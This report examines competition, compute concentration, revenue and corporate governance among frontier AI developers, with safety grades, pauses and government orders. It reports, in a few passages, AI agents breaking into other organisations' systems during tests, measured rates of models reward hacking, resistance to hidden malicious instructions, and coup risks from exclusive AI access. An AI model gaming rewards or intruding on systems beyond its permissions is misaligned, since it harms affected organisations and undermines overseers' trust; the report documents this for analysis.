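Two companies were clearly in front, but the others weren't far behind. Counting Chinese developers, at least nine companies had a model that scored about 149 or higher. GPT-5, which had led the field only the previous August, scored 150. Google probably used more computing power than Anthropic, yet its models scored lower, so computing power alone doesn't explain the differences in scores.

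By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its separate index when OpenAI released the model that autumn.

The economist DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, argues that if the top model's lead over competing models has shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. He may be right about the market, but the percentages are unreliable if they were calculated directly from index scores. The index has no natural zero, so adding 100 points to every score would shrink the percentages even though the models stayed the same.

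### Open models, Chinese companies and falling prices

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That gap had widened slightly since October 2025. It is larger for some dangerous skills. In October 2026 the best open model scored as well on cyber capabilities as the closed models had six to seven months earlier.

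Several of the strongest open models are Chinese. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of 4 to 14. This average goes back further than the four-month lag for open models, so comparing the two doesn't show that Chinese companies' closed models are worse.

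Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Chinese AI companies have gained many users but earn much less money than OpenAI and Anthropic. The investment firm Evli, citing Bloomberg, says Chinese models' share on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later. That figure excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

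Falling prices are the best evidence that customers benefit from the competition. Epoch AI reports that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level and the task. At the slowest rate, work that costs $900 today would cost $100 in a year, and at the fastest it would cost $1. No company can keep charging monopoly prices for long when prices fall this quickly.

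But building the newest models keeps getting more expensive. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $9 billion in the first half of 2026. The largest developers now plan data centres and other infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Last year's best AI is fairly cheap to use, but next year's is extremely expensive to build, so many companies can follow the leading developers but few can join them.

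### Revenue, spending and chips

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At October's pace, it would take in $81 billion a year. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Epoch researchers You and Bye (2026) put OpenAI's annual pace at over $40 billion in August, up from $13 billion a year earlier. These annual figures are extrapolated from recent sales, and neither company has yet taken in that much in a year.

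At its IPO price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar rights. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion that spring. These valuations suggest that investors don't expect competition to wipe out the profits, but they could be wrong, and Anthropic is still losing money. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, though most of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar liabilities, according to Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss*.

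Anthropic's $81 billion is less than 0.1% of the roughly $100 trillion the world produces each year. Under the illustrative rates in *The Windfall Clause*, a company would owe nothing until its profit, not its revenue, passed 0.1% of world output. So far, the extreme wealth the founders feared exists mostly in the value of shares.

The companies that own the data centres are spending much more. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that AI capital spending by the largest cloud and data-centre companies, led by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, was expected to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026. Some of this pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. The companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

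Epoch AI estimates that those four and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is the clearest sign of growing concentration, but Epoch can't trace every chip, compares chips by peak speed, and relies partly on analysts' guesses about who bought what from Nvidia.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and the five developers in the table combined probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer with enough money could in principle rent some of the rest, although Epoch thinks the top developers may take a much larger share in future.

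The companies also own parts of one another and supply one another with computing power. Amazon and Google each have a stake in Anthropic worth over $100 billion and sell it computing power. A group that includes Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to put another $26 billion into Anthropic at its listing, and Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI. SpaceX rents computers to both Google and Anthropic.

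In the race model, these ties should make everyone a little safer. Because Google owns part of Anthropic, it loses less if Anthropic wins, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety. But the ties also mean there are fewer independent centres of power than there are companies. If the two fell out, Anthropic would be in a dispute with a company that is its competitor, investor and supplier.

### Models the public can't use

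In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 but not Claude Mythos 5, so outsiders couldn't test Mythos 5 independently, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Even with Fable 5, an older model took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in a prelaunch evaluation by the company Artificial Analysis.

Anthropic has good safety reasons for such restrictions, since people could misuse a model that is very good at hacking. But *AI-Enabled Coups* lists exclusive access to powerful AI as one of three risk factors for a coup. Restricted models also make the count of leaders less reassuring, because a developer could be well ahead in private for months while the public ranking changed every seven weeks. Epoch starts counting a lead when a model is released, and its June data list an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without a score.

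### How few people control each company

Anthropic's seven founders and a trust, which had four members in October 2026, choose the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation's eight directors choose OpenAI's. Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have had most of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. So about two dozen people can choose the boards of the five developers in the table.

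This count covers only formal power, which OpenAI's staff overrode in 2023, and it leaves out the Chinese developers. But it shows why competition between companies only partly addresses the fear of domination. The lead could pass from OpenAI to Anthropic to Google every seven weeks without anyone outside this group gaining a say.

### Companies and governments

Governments still have powers over AI companies that the companies don't have over governments. Two state attorneys general made OpenAI accept conditions before it could restructure. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and China's share of AI computing power has fallen. Some chips still get through. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch considers consistent with smuggling. Even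 if the whole gap was smuggled chips, it is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies spend.

Politicians are also paying more attention. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Anthropic's chief executive a letter the month before the company's listing, warning that the sale could bring risk into the financial system. Her party will control both chambers of Congress in 2027. Congress could restrain these companies through regulation or taxes if it wanted to, which a letter can't do.

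Governments don't have frontier AI of their own. Companies built every model that has led Epoch's index, so an army or ministry that wants the best system has to get it from one of them, as the Pentagon did from Google. Smaller countries are in a weaker position. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by Poleg, draws on a database in which the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, though it doesn't cover all national AI investment. The US government could order an American developer to stop, but a country with no developers or large data centres could only keep the product out and go without it.

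### Workers' and owners' incomes

None of these measurements shows whether income is moving from workers to owners, and there doesn't seem to be a study that isolates AI's effect on labour's share of income. An effect would be hard to find yet. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in roughly $120 billion a year at recent rates. Even if all of it had come out of wages, labour's share of world output would have fallen by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If each dollar spent on AI replaced ten dollars of wages, the fall would be about one percentage point, but wages change for so many other reasons that even this could be hard to attribute to AI.

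### If AI takes over the research

The AI race is currently close partly because rivals can copy the leader. Fully automated research could make copying harder, and a lead might then compound.

Open models are now 8 points behind, or about four months of progress. If the leader began to improve ten times as fast and the others stayed four months behind, the gap would be 80 points. That is nearly twice the distance from GPT-4 to the best model of September 2026. Computing power would matter even more, because whoever had the most chips could run the most AI researchers.

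This calculation assumes the tenfold speed-up, so it can't be evidence that the speed-up will happen. Although the race is close today, one company might gain a decisive lead in a few years, or none ever might. People who expect a decisive lead need to show that AI is speeding up research at one company more than at its rivals.

There are early signs that AI is at least doing more of the research. Epoch reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about once a month. But researchers could use twice as much AI without making discoveries any faster. The trend also can't last long, since a year of monthly doubling would multiply their use by 4,096. If faster research were already giving one company a decisive lead, its released models would probably be pulling away from its competitors', unless it was holding back its best ones.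 In September 2026 OpenAI's best model was only two points ahead of Anthropic's.

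## Whether company structure changed what the companies did

An unusual structure matters if it leads a company to act differently than its managers or ordinary shareholders would have chosen. The table shows who could make that happen at each company, and whether they are known to have used that power.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who profits | Who can enforce the mission | Known use of that power |
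|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, within Google | Google | Alphabet's shareholders | An ethics board, under a secret contract | None |
| OpenAI, 2015 to 2025 | The directors themselves | From 2019, investors and staff up to a cap, then the nonprofit | The directors and two attorneys general | The directors removed Altman for less than a week in 2023, and the attorneys general set terms in 2025 |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | All shareholders, including the Foundation | The Foundation, the attorneys general and larger shareholders | None |
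| Anthropic | The trust (a majority) and the founders | Shareholders, though the founders have pledged 80% of their equity | The trust, by replacing directors, and larger shareholders, in court | The trust has elected directors but isn't known to have removed any |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Musk | SpaceX's shareholders, above all Musk | Nobody, since xAI gave up its benefit status | None |
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed | Investors and staff | Undisclosed | None |

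Altman's removal is the only known case in which directors or trustees responsible for protecting a company's mission overruled a chief executive. The other arrangements may still influence decisions. A manager who knows that a trust could replace the board may drop a reckless plan before anyone objects, and outsiders would never hear about it. A structure can also protect a careful manager from impatient shareholders.

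### Why missions give way to money

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study the AI Now Institute published in November, the law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and asks whether their legal forms affect what they do. All three say they want to benefit humanity. She describes each company's structure, assesses its practices, and concludes that all three follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

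Her explanation is that training and running AI costs so much that every developer has to keep raising money. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion, less than 4% of its $33.2 billion revenue. It may now depend less on new investors than it did when it designed the trust, though it still has enormous computing bills.

"Any tensions" is too strong, because Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract by refusing the government's terms. Lévesque's claim is also hard to refute, because when a company gives up money today, a critic can always say it was protecting its reputation to earn more later.

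The last part of Lévesque's study covers ways to enforce companies' missions. The table suggests this matters because nearly everyone with a known power to enforce a mission, apart from two attorneys general, owns shares in the company, sits on its board or chooses board members.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains more specifically where the pressure comes from, starting from a theory about listed companies by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a buyer who plans to abandon a company's principles offers $20 a share more than the market price. Someone with one share might give up $1,000 to avoid causing this. But if the chance that their share decides the outcome is 1 in 10,000, avoiding that risk is worth only 10 cents to them, so they sell. Managers expect this and put profit first themselves, so that nobody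 can gain by buying the company and doing the same.

OpenAI and Anthropic both took power away from shareholders, which is the usual remedy. The Harvard chapter argues that this left out the people who mattered most, whom it calls "superstakeholders". These are employees and suppliers who own part of the company and can also halt its work, whereas an ordinary shareholder can only vote, sue or sell. OpenAI's valuation in employee share sales rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off OpenAI's access to its servers.

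The theory fits Altman's return very well, but that is weak support because the chapter builds the theory around that episode. Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic gave Amazon and Google non-voting shares, which limits their formal power but not their leverage as suppliers. Employees don't always push for profit. Hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to reconsider a Pentagon contract, though such a protest hardly affects the value of their shares. OpenAI, by contrast, was arranging for its staff to sell their shares when the board dismissed Altman.

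*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also draws on research into businesses owned by charitable foundations, which are more common in Europe. Profit-minded managers are less likely to win over a foundation whose directors keep some distance from the business. By that standard, OpenAI was unwise to put seven of the Foundation's eight directors on the company's board. But the same research suggests that these businesses do well when the foundation's directors feel like owners. The chapter argues that Anthropic's trustees probably won't feel that way, since they serve one-year terms and two of the first five had already left.

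Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, also at Harvard Law School, have the opposite worry, that unelected directors can override shareholders. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) reports that they compare OpenAI and Anthropic with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream brand that Unilever used to own. In all three, investors supply the money but don't have the final say on how managers weigh profit against a social mission. Fried and Reiter may be right about the directors' powers even if Lévesque is right about what the companies have done so far, because a board can have the right to put the mission first and seldom use it.

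### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their conduct as well as their organisation. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reviewed evidence on 37 indicators that the institute had collected up to 3 June. They graded each company in six areas, from A (4 points) to F (0 points), and the institute averaged their grades.

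| Company | Overall | Score | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

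("Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.)

Anthropic ranked first, as one would expect if its structure made it more careful. But one of the indicators is the company's structure and mandate, so Anthropic gets credit for the structure itself. Anthropic still ranks first if the governance area is left out and the other five letter grades are averaged, with about 2.5 points, compared with 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind.

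Company structure explains the rest of the ranking less well. Google and Meta are both ordinary listed companies whose founders hold most of the votes, yet Google DeepMind scored much closer to OpenAI than to Meta.

The four companies with the lowest scores, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Answering the survey is itself an indicator, so their scores may be low partly because they didn't respond.

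The companies rank differently in tests of finished models. In December the start-up Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, in which an AI finds a loophole that earns a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's two best models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. But Google's newer Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they were reading. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only about 2.5% of the time.

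Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, so its good result for OpenAI needs independent confirmation. Even if the numbers are right, they measure a company's technical skill as well as how careful it is.

### Anthropic's pause pledge and its quarrel with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the protections its models need as they become more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges, and that some companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

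A promise to pause alone is valuable mainly because rivals might not pause. Once the promise depends on rivals pausing too, each company can wait for the others. The usual defence of this condition, that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone, was just as true when Anthropic made the promise.

It isn't publicly known who inside Anthropic decided to drop the pledge. By then the trust should have had the right to elect most of the directors, so the trustees could have tried to reverse the decision by replacing some of them. They either agreed with the change, didn't think it was worth opposing, or lost the argument in private. The change still stood in July, when the institute urged Anthropic to undo it. Four companies with very different structures had retreated in the same direction, which suggests competition influenced them more than their boards did.

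The dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that Anthropic can behave differently. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model without restrictions. Anthropic refused because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and surveillance inside the United States, and it lost the contract. Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose.

The government was pressing Anthropic to agree, so outside pressure can't explain the refusal. Amodei has publicly defended the company's limits, but it isn't clear whether the trustees were involved in the decision. Anthropic's structure may still have made refusal easier, because no investor could replace the board over a lost contract.

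The limits also allowed Anthropic to keep its promise about autonomous weapons while knowing little about how the military used its model. Reporters later asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike on Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the model, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a person had made the final decision. The institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

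### Pauses, withheld models and government orders

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some work in 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped more training in September. A few days later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal safety tests.

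These decisions were expensive for companies in a close race. Kolter's committee had the formal authority to order OpenAI to withhold the model, but it isn't clear whether the committee did so or the executives decided by themselves. The Future of Life Institute had already recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leadership override its internal Safety Advisory Group. The institute couldn't tell whether any internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

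A company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers also has ordinary reasons to stop, no matter who chooses its directors. It may face lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers. The pauses are therefore little evidence of whether structure mattered, unless the Foundation or the trust asked for more caution than the managers wanted. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn, so shelving the earlier version didn't keep the company out of the market for long.

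In other cases the government clearly made the decision. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model within days, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that OpenAI then limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess what the model could do, and released it to the public on 9 July. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation made no visible difference here, since officials treated the two companies similarly.

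### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would together control the pace of AI. The United States would seek a safety agreement with China while continuing to restrict technology exports. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

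The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. OpenAI later announced it was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to Zvi's *AI #197*.

The government has since taken up a similar idea. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House body had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. This modestly supports Anthropic's theory that one company's good example can spread. It also shows that a company without a trust can copy a safety measure, particularly if the government is asking for it.

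On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that the start had moved from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

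The six-week delay is nearly as long as the typical model has stayed at the top of Epoch's index, so Anthropic could lose its lead by waiting. The company's managers announced the delay, and no regulator is known to have required it. Ordinary shareholders couldn't have stopped it, because the founders and the trust control the votes. But a newly listed company with about $79 billion from its share sale could probably have delayed a model by six weeks under a conventional board too.

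Anthropic's other new measure is weaker. The company plans to try waiting 14 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Amodei wants a law that would make all developers wait 60 to 90 days, because a longer wait would hurt Anthropic more if its rivals didn't wait at all.

### Why the cases can't settle the question

Anthropic's structure may not explain why it refused the Pentagon's terms while Google, which has no trust, accepted similar ones. The two companies also have different chief executives, customers and histories. A quarrel with Washington could hurt Google's other businesses, such as search and cloud computing, whereas Anthropic mainly sells AI.

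The effect of a company's structure is especially hard to separate from the effect of its founders' beliefs. People who worry about AGI are more likely both to create a trust and to turn down a contract that troubles them, and they might have turned it down at a company with ordinary shares too.

Three companies are also a very small sample. Suppose someone predicts from the companies' structures that Anthropic will be the most careful, OpenAI the second most and Google the least. If structure had no effect and the order were random, the prediction would still be right one time in six.

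One could instead compare a company before and after it changes its structure. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under the same chief executive, and its grade in the safety index fell from C+ in the winter 2025 edition to C the following summer. But its models also became far more powerful in that time, and the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so nobody can tell how much the restructuring contributed to the lower grade.

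Regulation makes the comparison harder still. If officials delay a model before the trustees have to decide anything, nobody finds out whether the trustees would have stopped it. The most informative case would be if the managers wanted to release a model, the trust or the Foundation objected, and the company held it back, but no such case has become public.

### How the companies answer their critics

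Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes but says it has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He says he also tries to influence competitors by asking people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. According to him, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this.

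In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi finds the recruiting method clever but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no real choice. His larger objection is that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence while also encouraging them to be careful.

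On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems are safe, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", the Hindustan Times reported. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely.

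OpenAI responds that the Foundation still controls the company and has far more money for its mission than the old nonprofit had. Google defended its return to military work by arguing that democracies should lead in AI. A company might reasonably change its promises for either reason, but neither gives outsiders a way to stop further changes.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Some critics think they are too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*).

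Amodei agrees with him that laws are needed. He warned in the November essay that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. He also argued that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments can put the public at risk. Anthropic's trust has power only over Anthropic, so it can't stop another company from backing out.
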